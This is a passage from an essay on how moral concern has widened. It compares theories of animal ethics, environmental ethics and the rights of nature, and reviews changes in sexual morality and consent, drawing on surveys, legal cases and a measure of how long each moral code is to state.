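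Because Regan refuses to add up benefits, he needs further rules for cases where someone must be harmed. When the harms are comparable, he says, we should harm the few rather than the many, and when they are not, we should spare whoever would suffer the greatest harm. In his best-known example, four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four. Regan says the dog should go overboard, since death would harm any of the people more, and that the same would hold if the choice were between one person and a million dogs. Many readers find this hard to reconcile with equal inherent value.

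Nussbaum extends to animals the list of capabilities she drew up for people. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) and *Justice for Animals* (2023), she argues that an animal should be able to live the kind of life characteristic of its species. Even a hen that feels no pain has lost something if it can never spread its wings, scratch the ground or make a nest. This may be a single principle, but applying it takes more than biology. Biologists can tell us only what an animal does, and Nussbaum has to judge which of those activities deserve protection. For example, she does not think a zoo should give its tiger live gazelles, and she approves of a zoo that gave its tiger a large ball on a rope to fight with instead. People would have to make judgements like this for every species in their care.

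Shelly Kagan's view is closer to common opinion. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), he argues that moral status comes in degrees, according to how sophisticated a being's mental capacities are. A person's headache therefore matters more than an equally painful headache in a rabbit. Applied strictly, this would rank clever people above dull ones. Kagan suggests that a workable system would have only a few levels, with all persons on the same one. He also has to explain the standing of humans with severe mental disabilities, and suggests it matters that they could have been persons. Each of these additions lengthens the theory. Even with just eight levels, assigning ten species to them takes thirty bits, three per species, while Singer's weights take none.

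### Fifty people or two thousand hens

Suppose a charity can afford only one of two projects. The first would spare fifty people a painful week in which each would suffer 10 units. The second would spare two thousand hens a painful week in which each would suffer 2 units on the same scale.

| View | People | Hens | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 50 × 10 = 500 | 2,000 × 2 = 4,000 | Hens |
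| A hen's suffering counts one tenth | 500 | 4,000 × 0.1 = 400 | People |

The ranking changes when a hen's suffering counts one eighth as much as a person's, since 500 is one eighth of 4,000. Kagan's method doesn't specify the fraction, so someone has to choose it. Regan would reject this arithmetic and ask whether anyone is treating the hens merely as a resource.

The 2 units are also a guess. The research group Rethink Priorities has tried to estimate how good or bad a chicken's experiences can get compared with a human's. Its central estimate is about a third, but its 90 per cent range runs from 0.002 to 0.87. If the hens' week is as bad for them, relative to their capacity, as the people's week is for the people, then the hens' total could be anywhere from 40 to more than 17,000 units. Equal weight would favour the people at the low end of that range and the hens at the high end. So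 two people who accept Singer's principle could disagree about the charity as sharply as Singer and Kagan do. If the charity chose the people, an observer couldn't tell whether it gives hens less status or thinks they suffer less.

### Questions that come with a wider scope

Once sentience is the boundary, we have to find out which beings are sentient. In the first edition of *Animal Liberation*, Singer drew the line somewhere between a shrimp and an oyster. Researchers look for behaviour that is more than a reflex. In one experiment, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave small electric shocks to hermit crabs inside their shells, and found that the crabs were more likely to abandon a kind of shell they disliked than one they preferred. The crabs seem to weigh the shock against the value of the shell, which is more than a reflex. In the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), scientists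 and philosophers said there was strong support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects.

These are mostly questions of fact, and the answers would not add a moral principle. But deciding how to act without the answers also takes moral judgement. If there is a 5 per cent chance that shrimps suffer, people might give their suffering one twentieth of its full weight, ignore it as too speculative, or take only cheap precautions. The principle that sentience matters doesn't determine which of these rules they should adopt.

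Wild animals raise a harder problem. A female cod lays millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of her offspring live to breed. Many of the rest die as larvae, which may feel nothing, but wild mammals and birds also die young in large numbers, of hunger, cold and predators. Singer's principle also covers suffering that no human caused. He has been reluctant to recommend intervening, mainly because people have a poor record of managing nature, a practical objection that better knowledge could remove. Regan thinks people should leave wild animals alone, because a lion is not a moral agent and so does not violate a gazelle's rights. Nussbaum thinks humans already control so much of the world's habitat that they should sometimes intervene. Many environmentalists value predators and would resist such intervention.

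Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that people with different moral theories may agree on the first items in a list of improvements but disagree about later ones. Singer, Regan, Nussbaum and Kagan all condemn factory farming, for example, but disagree about whether humans should protect prey from lions.

### What people say, vote for and eat

Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025, according to Forethought, people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reports that the number of chickens slaughtered rose from about 6.6 billion in 1961 to about 75 billion in 2022, or about 200 million a day. That is an increase from roughly two to nine per person alive. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke, who study fish welfare, estimate that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019.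 Lawmakers began to write sentience into law in the same century that people confined more animals than ever before.

Many people who say they want farm animals treated better still eat meat. In a 2023 survey for the European Commission, 84 per cent of respondents wanted better protection for farm animals in their country. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, found that 49 per cent of American adults supported a ban on factory farming and 47 per cent a ban on slaughterhouses. Yet in 2023 only about 5 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they were vegetarian or vegan.

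Votes are better evidence than surveys, because voters know the result will bind them. In 2018 about 63 per cent of California's voters backed minimum space requirements for hens, sows and calves. But about the same share of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming in 2022, and in 2024 Denver's voters rejected a proposal to close the city's slaughterhouse by a similar margin. People seem willing to pay for farm animals to have more space, but not to give up meat.

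The gap might mean that most people don't hold Singer's principle, or that they hold it but find it inconvenient. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian (2010) gave volunteers either dried beef or nuts, then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef thought fewer animals deserved moral concern, which suggests that people adjust their principles to fit what they eat.

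Argument can also work in the other direction. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) had half the students in several large philosophy classes study the ethics of eating meat, while the other half studied charitable giving. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. In campus café records, the share of the first group's food purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while the second group's share did not change. The effect was modest and the study covered only one university, but it is rare direct evidence that reflection changed what people did.

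Other obstacles have little to do with argument. Sauer reports findings that people feel much less concern for two individuals than for one identifiable individual, which suggests they may struggle to care about 70 billion farmed animals. Enslaved people could strike, revolt and testify, and Anderson thinks such contention corrects the moral judgements of the powerful. Hens cannot do any of this, as Forethought points out, so they depend on humans' solitary reflection, which Anderson distrusts.

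### The four questions

The law has extended moral concern to more animals, from a few working animals in Britain in 1822 to all vertebrates and some invertebrates there today. This widening has not been steady, since Ashoka protected creatures that most states still ignore. The weight given to animals' interests has changed much less. Farmers may lawfully do things to a pig that a dog's owner would be prosecuted for, and US federal officials do not apply the humane slaughter law to chickens, which make up the great majority of land animals killed in the country. Like the partial rights of freed people, this unequal treatment makes the moral code longer.

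Suffering is an old moral consideration. The best candidate for a new one is the idea that an animal has a claim to behave naturally even if confinement would not make it suffer. European regulators already require nests and perches for hens, though they justify these partly by the distress of hens without them.

People in many countries have given up animal sacrifice, bear-baiting and the theory, common among followers of Descartes, that animals are machines that feel nothing, but most still believe that humans matter more than other animals.

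Under Singer's principle, nearly everything that reformers have banned is wrong, and so is much that they haven't. Accepting it as the only principle would mean helping the hens in the charity example, at least on the figures given there, and treating wild animals' suffering as a reason to intervene. Most people reject both conclusions but accept the rule that nobody should make animals suffer needlessly. That rule is nearly as short as Singer's, and Porphyry would have recognized it. He thought that killing an animal for the pleasure of eating it was a clear case of needless harm, but most people who accept the rule today do not.

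## Land, species and ecosystems: whether concern for nature is a separate value

Arguments on behalf of animals concern individuals, such as a hen suffering in a cage. Conservationists also want to save species, forests and rivers, none of which can suffer, and sometimes they kill healthy animals to do it. They may want this only for the sake of the people and animals that depend on forests and rivers, in which case conservation applies old values to new facts. But if people value a forest for its own sake, they hold a value that they couldn't have reached by extending sympathy to one more kind of individual.

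### Leopold's third step

The American forester Aldo Leopold begins *The Land Ethic* (1949) with Odysseus, who came home from Troy and hanged a dozen slave girls on one rope. The Greeks had a sense of right and wrong, but they did not apply it to the girls because they regarded them as property. Leopold thought Americans treated land the same way. In his account, the earliest ethics governed how individuals treat each other, and later ones governed how individuals relate to society. The next would govern how people treat soils, waters, plants and animals, which he collectively called the land.

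Leopold's land ethic resembles the expanding circle of Lecky and Singer, but its object of concern is different. Leopold wanted people to respect their fellow members of the land community and also "the community as such". He judged an action by whether it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", meaning all the living things of a place together with the soil and water they depend on. This test does not refer to individuals. Extending a rule against cruelty from people to deer keeps the rule and enlarges the group it covers, but someone who cares about the forest as such may want fewer deer. The historian Roderick Nash described rights as spreading from English noblemen to all men, women, black people, workers, animals, species and finally ecosystems. The philosopher Laura Westra replied that the step to ecosystems differs in kind from the earlier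 ones.

Leopold thought people needed such an ethic because appeals to self-interest had failed. In 1933 the government offered farmers in southwestern Wisconsin free labour and machinery if they would adopt soil-saving practices for five years. Many accepted, but afterwards they kept only the practices that paid. In 1937 the state let each county write its own rules for land use, and a decade later no county had written one. Leopold also doubted that more than 5 per cent of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin had any economic use. When songbirds seemed to be disappearing, ornithologists trying to save them argued, on shaky evidence, that insects would get out of control without them.

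His principle is short, but defining "biotic community" takes a good deal of ecology, and that definition counts towards the principle's length. Integrity, stability and beauty can also conflict. A prairie that burns every few years is not very stable, but if people put out the fires, trees may crowd out the prairie plants.

### The last man

Someone could accept everything Leopold reported about Wisconsin and conclude only that the farmers were short-sighted about their own interests. In *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, Routley (1973) devised a case that leaves out human interests.

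1. Civilization has collapsed, and one man is left alive. Nobody will come after him.
2. Before he dies, he destroys every other living thing he can, painlessly if you like.
3. He harms no other person, because there are none and never will be.
4. Routley took the dominant Western view to be that people may do as they wish if they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. On that view, the last man does nothing wrong.
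5. Most people who consider the case think he does. They must either give up that judgement or admit that the dominant view is incomplete.

Routley, who later changed his name to Sylvan, was thinking of forests. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *A new kind of ethics*, in the 1970s he and the philosopher Val Plumwood fought plans to clear ancient hardwood forests.

One reply is that the last man harms animals. Even a painless death deprives an animal of the rest of its life, so Singer can condemn him without valuing trees. To test this, suppose a disease has already killed every animal, and the dying man sets a fire that will burn the last forest after his death. Many people still object, which means their morality includes something that a theory based on sentience leaves out. If they no longer objected, concern for sentient beings would explain their original judgement,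 and conservation would need no new principle.

Another reply is that the last man's act shows a flaw in his character. In a 1983 essay, the philosopher Thomas Hill imagined a neighbour who tears out a garden full of flowers and covers it with asphalt. Hill suggested asking what sort of person would do that, and thought such people often lack humility. This explains the objection to the last man without attributing rights or value to the trees. But the reply also has to explain why levelling a heap of gravel shows no lack of humility. If the difference is that the forest deserved better, the reply depends on the separate value it was meant to avoid. If the difference is that people who destroy forests tend to treat other people badly, the explanation doesn't apply to the last man, because no other people are left. Hill could say that humility includes caring about things apart from their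 use to oneself, but then the virtue would include at least part of the separate value.

People can also reject the intuition. They formed it in a world where destroying a forest nearly always hurt somebody, and they may be applying a habit where its reason no longer holds. At least one philosopher, G. E. Moore, gave up a similar judgement. In 1903 he asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. By 1912 he held that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some consciousness. This gave him a simpler account of value, but it would simplify other people's values only if they changed their minds too.

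Some philosophers tried to avoid the choice by defining "moral" or "value" to cover only human interests. Routley and Routley answered in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* that ordinary usage has no such restriction, so the definition is a substantive claim that people can reject.

### The whole against its parts

In *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980), the philosopher J. Baird Callicott took the good of the biotic community as the ultimate measure of right and wrong. He argued that people may have a duty to shoot deer when a forest has too many. He gave a honey bee a stronger claim to consideration than a rabbit, because the bee matters more to the working of nature, even though the rabbit has the richer mental life. He considered a herd of cattle at least as much of a blight on the landscape as a fleet of off-road vehicles. He applied the same reasoning to human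 beings and suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears.

Sagoff (1984) argued in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics* that if people must relieve animal suffering wherever they can at reasonable cost, they should concentrate on the wild, where most of it occurs. Governments could put out surplus grain laced with contraceptives, heat the animals' dens in winter and turn national parks into humane farms. Sagoff meant these proposals as an objection. He thought animal liberationists had to take them seriously, while environmentalists had to see them as refuting the principle. People who merely oppose cruelty avoid this dilemma, but he thought their principle provided no basis for protecting ecosystems. Most people accept a similar rule against needless suffering, which conflicts little with conservation but doesn't imply it.

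Tom Regan objected that holism, the view that the good of the whole comes first, lets people sacrifice individuals, and he called it "environmental fascism". As *Inherit the Wasteland* explains the worry, if people may cull a species that threatens the whole, consistency seems to permit culling humans too. Regan hoped to protect nature without holism, and asked whether respecting the rights of the individuals in a biotic community would also preserve the community. Sagoff called this an empirical question and answered "no". Natural selection works by killing most individuals before they can breed, so he doubted that anyone could preserve that process out of respect for their rights.

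Over two decades, Callicott moved from one principle to several duties and a procedure for ranking them. In *'Back Together Again' Again*, Callicott (1998) repudiated many of his earlier conclusions and argued that people belong to many communities at once, from the family to the nation to the land, and have duties to each. These duties can conflict, and in 1999 he published two rules of priority. The first puts duties to closer and older communities before duties to newer and more distant ones. The second puts duties that arise from stronger interests before duties that arise from weaker ones, and it overrides the first if they disagree. A logger's family comes before an old forest under the first rule, but the forest may still take priority under the second if the family would lose only a particular job and the forest would be gone for good.

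Dale Jamieson tried to base environmental ethics on concern for animals instead. On his view, only beings that can suffer or enjoy their lives have primary value. Everything else has derivative value, because such beings value it, though they may value it for its own sake. This theory has fewer kinds of independent value than Callicott's, but Jamieson allowed that derivative value sometimes outweighs primary value. His example was Churchill moving works of art out of wartime London with resources that could have saved lives. Callicott pointed out that Jamieson still needed to explain when derivative value may take priority.

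### Poisoning possums to save parrots

These views disagree about a choice New Zealand faces. Its birds evolved with no land mammals except bats, and many nest on the ground or can't fly. Settlers brought rats, stoats and Australian brushtail possums, which eat eggs and chicks. By 1995 conservationists knew of only 51 surviving kākāpō, a large flightless parrot. In 2016 the government announced that it would rid the country of rats, stoats and possums by 2050. Its conservation officers trap the animals and drop poisoned bait from helicopters.

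A follower of Singer would compare the suffering on each side. Predators kill chicks painfully, but a poisoned possum suffers too, and most of the chicks saved would soon die of something else. Poisoning could therefore increase or reduce total suffering. The comparison would be the same if the chicks were blackbirds, which settlers brought from England and which are in no danger of extinction.

Regan would forbid the poisoning. On his view, a stoat, like a lion, violates no rights when it kills, and a kākāpō's rarity does not strengthen its right to life. Callicott's 1980 position would support the poisoning, since the predators are destroying the native community.

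Australia protects the possum and New Zealand poisons it, though the animal can feel the same pain in both countries. This is good evidence that suffering alone doesn't decide whether people protect or kill it. But New Zealanders do not ignore the pain. They argue about the poison, and government advisers publish guidelines for testing how quickly a trap makes an animal unconscious. So the people who support killing possums seem to care about both the native birds and the possum's suffering, and give priority to the birds.

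Suppose officers deal with forty kinds of bird and mammal and kill ten of those kinds. Without the idea of a native species, they need about 30 bits, or log2 C(40,10), to specify which ten, and each country needs its own list. With that idea, they can use the same rule everywhere and remove introduced animals that threaten to wipe out native ones. Adding this value shortens the description of the morality of people who already make these judgements, but lengthens the description of the older morality, in which nobody cared where an animal's ancestors came from.

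Defining "native" adds to the length, and some cases are disputed. Māori brought the kiore, or Pacific rat, to New Zealand centuries before Europeans arrived. The Ngātiwai people, who regard it as a treasure, objected when conservation officers planned to remove it from an island reserve.

### Norton's convergence hypothesis

The American philosopher Bryan Norton thought that environmentalists' disputes about value matter less in practice than they seem to. In *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991), he predicted that human-centred and nature-centred ethics would recommend the same policies if people took a broad and long enough view of human interests. He called this the convergence hypothesis. He counted more than income among those interests, since a forest also gives people beauty, knowledge and a chance to reconsider what they want. A woman who wants clean water for her great-grandchildren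 and a woman who respects the river itself will both try to stop a factory from dumping mercury into the water.

Ben Minteer and Robert Manning tested the hypothesis in 2000 by surveying Vermonters about their values and about how officials should manage a national forest. They concluded that the results supported a general version of the hypothesis. But they studied only one state, and survey respondents don't have to pay for the policies they choose.

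Leopold's farmers look like evidence against Norton, though he could reply that they took a narrow view of their interests. Callicott offers a better counterexample, an undiscovered plant that closely resembles its relatives and has no use and no unique role in its ecosystem. Its extinction would hardly harm anyone. Norton could answer that nobody knows in advance which species will prove useful, so a prudent society saves them all. That is a good reason to protect species in general, but it doesn't explain why New Zealanders spend so much on one species of parrot.

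People may spend money on the parrot because they love it, and Norton counts love among human interests. His hypothesis is then hard to refute, because any wish to save a species already counts as a human interest.

Norton's prediction is about policies, and people can agree on a policy for different reasons, as Maritain's delegates did on human rights. If he is right, we can't tell from most conservation laws whether people value nature for its own sake, since a human-centred ethic would have led to the same laws. The two motives can be distinguished only where no human interests are at stake, as in Routley's imaginary case.

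### Rights for nature in law

Some recent laws do state the reasons for protecting nature. In 2008 Ecuadorians approved a constitution that gives rights to "Nature, or Pacha Mama", the Andean earth mother, including respect for its existence and its life cycles. It also gives nature a right to restoration, separate from any compensation that people receive, so a company whose oil spill ruins a river must repair the river as well as pay the people who fished there. A society that valued the river only for its fish could stop at compensation if those people preferred the money.

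Ecuador's constitutional court relied on the rights of nature in 2021 to stop mining in Los Cedros, a cloud forest. Marroquín (2025), in *Rights of Nature and Their Interpretive Role in Future Legal Argumentation*, sees such rulings as a laboratory of legal reasoning. The state still depends on oil, but in 2023 about 59 per cent of voters chose to end drilling in part of Yasuní National Park despite the lost revenue. They had several reasons, including the safety of Indigenous people who avoid contact with outsiders.

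In 2017 New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, describing it as "an indivisible and living whole". The river has two representatives, one nominated by its Māori tribes and one by the government. The Act settled a grievance that the tribes had pursued since the nineteenth century, and it left existing rights to use the water in place. Legal personhood alone is weak evidence that people value the river for its own sake, since companies are legal persons too and hardly anyone values a company's survival in that way.

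The Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognized nature as a subject of rights in its 2025 climate opinion, by a vote of four to three (Earth Law Center, *In Landmark Opinion, Inter-American Court of Human Rights Recognizes Rights of Nature*). Martin (2026), in *Nature as a Rights-Holder?*, reads the opinion as moving beyond a human-centred framework. Verfassungsblog's *The Bloom of Nature's Rights* (2025) describes it as the start of a paradigm centred on ecosystems.

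The passages in Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights Advisory Opinion 32/25* are more ambiguous. The judges referred to nature's right to conserve its essential ecological processes, which sounds like a new value. But they also wrote that recognizing nature's rights "does not introduce content that is alien" to the region's human rights system, and that it expresses the interdependence of human rights and the environment. On that reasoning, nature's rights are a derived norm that helps protect people. Like Warren and Brandeis, the judges had a motive to present a new principle as an old one.

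### Whether the value is older

Ecuador's constitution and the Whanganui Act both draw on Indigenous ideas, so their drafters may have been recovering an old value. Māori genealogies include rivers and mountains as relatives, and the Whanganui tribes have a saying, "I am the river and the river is me." Andean farmers make offerings to Pachamama and hope for good harvests in return. Leopold thought that individual thinkers since Ezekiel and Isaiah had considered it wrong to despoil the land.

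These traditions differ from the land ethic in what people owe and to whom. The Whanganui tribes have a bond with their own river, much as people have special duties to their own grandparents, while Leopold's principle applies to any biotic community. A farmer who makes an offering to Pachamama is keeping up a relationship with someone who can be generous or angry, but an ecologist doesn't expect an ecosystem to notice what people do for it.

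The idea that people can owe something to a river is old in some societies, and lawmakers in New Zealand and Ecuador learned it partly from them. The aim of preserving every species is probably newer. Polynesian settlers in New Zealand hunted the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, to extinction within a couple of centuries. European naturalists did not establish that species could die out until around 1800, and people could hardly treat extinction as a wrong in itself before they knew that it happened.

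### The four questions

Moral concern has widened from individuals to species, rivers and ecosystems, although the law reflects this in only a few places. These concerns usually carry little weight. New Zealand's government is willing to kill millions of possums to protect native birds, but Parliament did not cancel existing water rights to protect the Whanganui River.

The survival of a species is a new kind of consideration for most modern legal systems. It can't be derived from concern about suffering, because it leads people to poison animals that feel pain to save birds that may feel no more pain than those animals do. It could be derived from human interests if Norton is right, but only if those interests include caring about species for their own sake.

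People dropped the idea that wild predators are simply vermin. In 1949 Leopold complained that the American authorities were wiping out the timber wolf. In 1995 the federal government brought wolves back to Yellowstone National Park, despite opposition from ranchers. But most people in these countries still think of land as property.

Leopold's principle covers the kākāpō, the wolves and the last man's forest. If it were the only principle, it would also justify reducing the human population by force for the good of the land, which nearly everyone rejects, including Callicott since he revised his view. Singer's principle avoids that conclusion but gives people no reason to prefer a kākāpō to a blackbird. Most conservationists reject both results, so any statement of their morality must include concern for individuals, concern for species and ecosystems, and some way of ranking them when they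 conflict.

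## Sexual morality: old prohibitions dropped and consent elaborated

Changes in sexual morality have mostly removed prohibitions. Within a century, people in many countries stopped condemning contraception, sex before marriage, homosexuality and marriage between people of different races or religions. Philosophers call it demoralization when people stop treating a matter as a moral one. But over the same period people began to make much more detailed demands about consent, so sexual morality as a whole became simpler only if those demands follow from a principle people already held.

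### The old rules and the reasons for them

Some defenders of the old rules appealed to purity, as when the US Congress banned contraceptives from the post in 1873 in the same act that banned obscene pictures. Others appealed to divine command. In 1968 Pope Paul VI restated the Catholic teaching that all sex within marriage must remain open to conceiving a child. When Richard and Mildred Loving broke Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, the trial judge wrote that God had put the races on separate continents because he did not intend them to mix.

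Some rules also protected honour. Until 1981 Italian law gave a much lighter sentence to a man who killed his wife, daughter or sister in anger on discovering her in an illicit affair, and let a rapist escape punishment by marrying his victim. Other rules protected family order by settling who a child's father was, who would inherit and what religion the child would be raised in. In Ireland until 1870, a marriage between a Catholic and a Protestant was void if a Catholic priest conducted it.

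A single rule often rested on several of these reasons. Sex before marriage offended God, shamed the woman's father and could leave a child with no legal father. Reliable contraception weakened only the last reason.

### The Wolfenden Report

Britain reviewed one of these rules unusually openly. Parliament banned sexual acts between men in 1885, and by 1954 the courts were imprisoning more than a thousand men a year for them, according to the UK Parliament web page *Wolfenden Report*. In August 1954 the government asked a committee under John Wolfenden, a university vice-chancellor, to review the law on homosexuality and prostitution. The committee's report, published in September 1957, recommended that sex between consenting men in private should no longer be a crime.

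The committee held that the criminal law exists to keep public order and decency, to protect people from what is offensive or injurious, and to guard vulnerable people against exploitation and corruption. It considered other private conduct "in brief and crude terms, not the law's business". The historian Jeffrey Weeks traces this reasoning to Bentham, who called homosexuality an "imaginary offence", and to John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued for what philosophers call the harm principle, that the state may interfere with a person against his will only to prevent harm to others.

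The committee did not claim that homosexuality was morally acceptable, and said that leaving private immorality alone did not mean condoning it. *Wolfenden Report*, a summary by the legal charity Human Dignity Trust, notes that the committee also recommended an age of consent of 21. The age for girls was then 16. Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967. By then legislators had applied the harm principle to what the state may punish, but people could still judge right and wrong by other principles.

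### Devlin and Hart

In *The Enforcement of Morals*, the judge Patrick Devlin (1959) objected to the committee's principle but took no position on its recommendations. He argued that if the criminal law existed only to protect individuals, they could waive its protection, yet a murderer can't plead that his victim asked to die. He inferred that the killer has broken a moral principle on which society rests, and thought the laws against duelling, suicide pacts and incest between brother and sister could be based only on such principles.

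Devlin held that shared ideas of good and evil keep a society together. In England a non-Christian had to accept monogamy because it was "built into the house in which we live". Society could therefore suppress vice for the same reason it suppresses treason. He wanted lawmakers to use this power sparingly, and only against conduct that ordinary people found intolerable. His test was whether twelve people drawn at random for a jury would agree after discussion. He did not expect them to reason their way to a verdict, because he thought society's moral judgements depend on common sense and feeling.

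H. L. A. Hart, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, replied to Devlin in a 1959 essay and in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He explained the murder example as paternalism, since lawmakers sometimes protect people from their own choices, as when they restrict the sale of drugs. He agreed that a society needs some shared morality, such as rules against violence, but denied that every part of its morality is essential. Devlin had given no evidence that people who break sexual conventions become worse citizens in other ways. Hart also thought people should examine their disgust before basing laws on it, since it might rest on ignorance or superstition.

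Hart's answer made his theory longer than Mill's, which rejected paternalism towards sane adults. British judges have also kept part of Devlin's view. In 1993 the House of Lords voted three to two to uphold the convictions of a group of men who had injured each other in consensual sadomasochistic sex.

Devlin was partly right about marriage. He thought it would be in danger if people judged adultery for themselves, and marriage rates in England and Wales have since fallen to the lowest on record. But British society has not disintegrated. Devlin could reply that a new common morality has replaced the old one, but he would then be conceding Hart's point that a society can survive a change in its morality.

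### What people stopped condemning

Britain's moral standards changed, although Devlin supposed that a society's standards stay fixed while its tolerance for breaches of them rises and falls. *A liberalisation in attitudes?* (Clery, 2023) reports answers to questions that interviewers have asked the British public since 1983.

| "Always wrong" | 1983 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex before marriage | 16% | 4% |
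| Sex between two adults of the same sex | 50% | 9% |
| Sex between a married person and someone other than their spouse | 58% | 57% |

Over the same period, the share who thought same-sex relations "not wrong at all" rose from 17 to 67 per cent. The British did not become more tolerant of adultery, as they would have if they had simply become more permissive. The harm principle condemns most adultery, because an adulterer usually deceives someone who was promised fidelity, but it permits the other two kinds of conduct. This pattern is the best evidence that one principle displaced many rules, although the interviewers didn't ask people for their reasons.

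Dropping old prohibitions can make a sexual code much shorter. Suppose a code can refer to any of twenty features of a couple, and the old code made the morality of sex depend on six of them: consent to the marriage, marital status, sex, race, religion and use of contraception. Specifying those six takes about 15.2 bits. A new code that depends only on consent takes about 4.3 bits, so it is about 11 bits shorter.

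Consent doesn't explain everything people still believe, however. In the United States, Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that 17 per cent of Democrats consider polygamy morally acceptable, while 81 per cent accept gay or lesbian relations. Some may object to polygamy because they think it harms women in practice. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues tried to exclude such reasons with a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, enjoy it and tell nobody. Most of the students they interviewed condemned the pair, and many still did after running out of reasons. The harm principle can't justify their judgement.

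Surveys also can't show whether homosexuality has been demoralized in the strict sense. Gallup (2026) asks whether gay or lesbian relations are "morally acceptable" or "morally wrong", and about 1 per cent of respondents volunteer that such relations are not a moral issue. But the interviewers don't offer that answer, so people who never think of homosexuality as a moral question probably say "acceptable".

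### The recent reversal

The share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 64 per cent in 2023 and was 62 per cent in May 2026. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023, and was 65 per cent in 2026. The margin of error on the moral question is about five points, so the small changes since 2023 may be noise, but the fall from the peak is probably real.

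Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) attributes most of the decline to Republicans. Their acceptance of same-sex relations has dropped 21 points since 2022, to 35 per cent, while Democrats' views have hardly changed. Acceptance of changing one's gender fell from 46 to 38 per cent in five years. Even acceptance of birth control has slipped to 83 per cent, the lowest since Gallup began asking about it in 2012.

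Measured support for same-sex marriage depends on the pollster. Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US* reports a July 2026 Economist/YouGov poll that found 54 per cent in favour and 13 per cent unsure. In the same article, Tony Perkins, president of the conservative Family Research Council, argues that once marriage no longer means the union of a man and a woman, people struggle to explain why mothers and fathers matter. Devlin made much the same argument about abandoning monogamy.

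The decline extends beyond the United States. Ipsos (2025) found that average support across 23 countries for same-sex marriage or some other legal recognition of same-sex couples fell from 74 per cent in 2021 to 69 per cent in 2025. Ipsos (2026) reports 66 per cent across 26 countries, ranging from 85 per cent in the Netherlands and Spain to 32 per cent in Türkiye, but also finds attitudes stabilising on several measures.

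Americans are still far more accepting than they were in 2001, so the reversal has undone only part of the change. But a 21-point swing in four years among one party's supporters looks more like people moving with their group than finding a flaw in an argument. Some of the earlier rise in acceptance may have had the same cause. Clery found that British views of sex before marriage changed mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. Views of homosexuality also changed within every generation, and approval dipped in the 1980s, when AIDS arrived and Parliament barred local councils from promoting homosexuality.

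### What counts as consent

The old rules had also protected people, though clumsily. In nineteenth-century England a father could sue the man who seduced his daughter, but he sued for the loss of her services, and it didn't matter whether she had consented. Once people stopped judging sex by whether the couple were married, they had to consider more carefully whether each partner was willing.

For centuries English lawyers held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale explained that by marrying she had given a consent she could not take back. Nebraska abolished this exemption in 1976, and the House of Lords did so for England in 1991. The reform shortened the law by removing an exception for husbands. It also changed the idea of consent, which a wife now had to give to each act and could withdraw.

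Sexual harassment did not have a name until 1975. Carmita Wood had left her job at Cornell University, saying that a senior physicist kept touching her, and the state refused her unemployment benefits. The women who organized a public meeting on her behalf chose the term "sexual harassment". The philosopher Miranda Fricker cites Wood's case to argue that women had suffered this treatment without a shared concept with which to explain it, even to themselves. In 1979 Catharine MacKinnon argued that harassment was a form of sex discrimination, and in 1986 the US Supreme Court agreed. Mechelle Vinson, a bank employee, said that she had slept with her supervisor dozens of times because she was afraid of losing her job. The Court held that the question was whether she had welcomed his advances, so it was not enough for the bank to show that nobody had forced her.

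More recently, lawmakers have changed what counts as consent. In 2014 California required colleges that receive state funds to apply an "affirmative consent" standard, under which silence or a lack of resistance is not consent. Sweden made rape depend on whether participation was voluntary in 2018, and France added consent to its definition of rape in 2025.

Affirmative consent is less of an elaboration than it seems, because it moves the line drawn by earlier rules without making the rule longer. Suppose a person can agree, stay silent, say no or fight back. Older American courts often convicted a man of rape only if the woman had fought back. Under "no means no", a refusal is enough, and under affirmative consent, anything short of agreement is enough. Each rule draws one line between neighbouring responses. There are three places to draw it, so specifying any one of the rules takes about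 1.6 bits.

The consent rule gets its length from the conditions under which a yes does not count. People now commonly list at least five: the person is too young, too drunk, deceived, threatened or under the other's authority. If these had to be picked out separately from the nineteen features left in the earlier example, specifying them would take about 13.5 bits, more than the 11 bits saved by dropping the old prohibitions. If they all follow from the idea that consent must be free and informed, they add almost no length.

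Most of them do seem to follow. A child does not understand what she is agreeing to, and a prisoner can't safely refuse a guard. US officials estimated that 65,700 inmates had sex with prison staff "willingly" in 2008, but every state makes this a crime, because guards can put an inmate in solitary confinement or lengthen his sentence. Concern about power also predates the 1970s. In 1957 the Wolfenden committee wanted to protect people in "official or economic dependence". In *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, Ruiz (2026) treats a better understanding of consent as a change in moral concepts, separate from any change in whom people care about.

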